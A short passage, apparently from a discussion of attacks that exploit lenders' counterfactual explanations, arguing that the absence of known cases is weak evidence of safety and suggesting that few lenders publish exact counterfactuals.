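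The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that lenders are safe, because such attacks are hard to detect. Another, simpler explanation is that very few lenders give the public exact counterfactuals to copy from.
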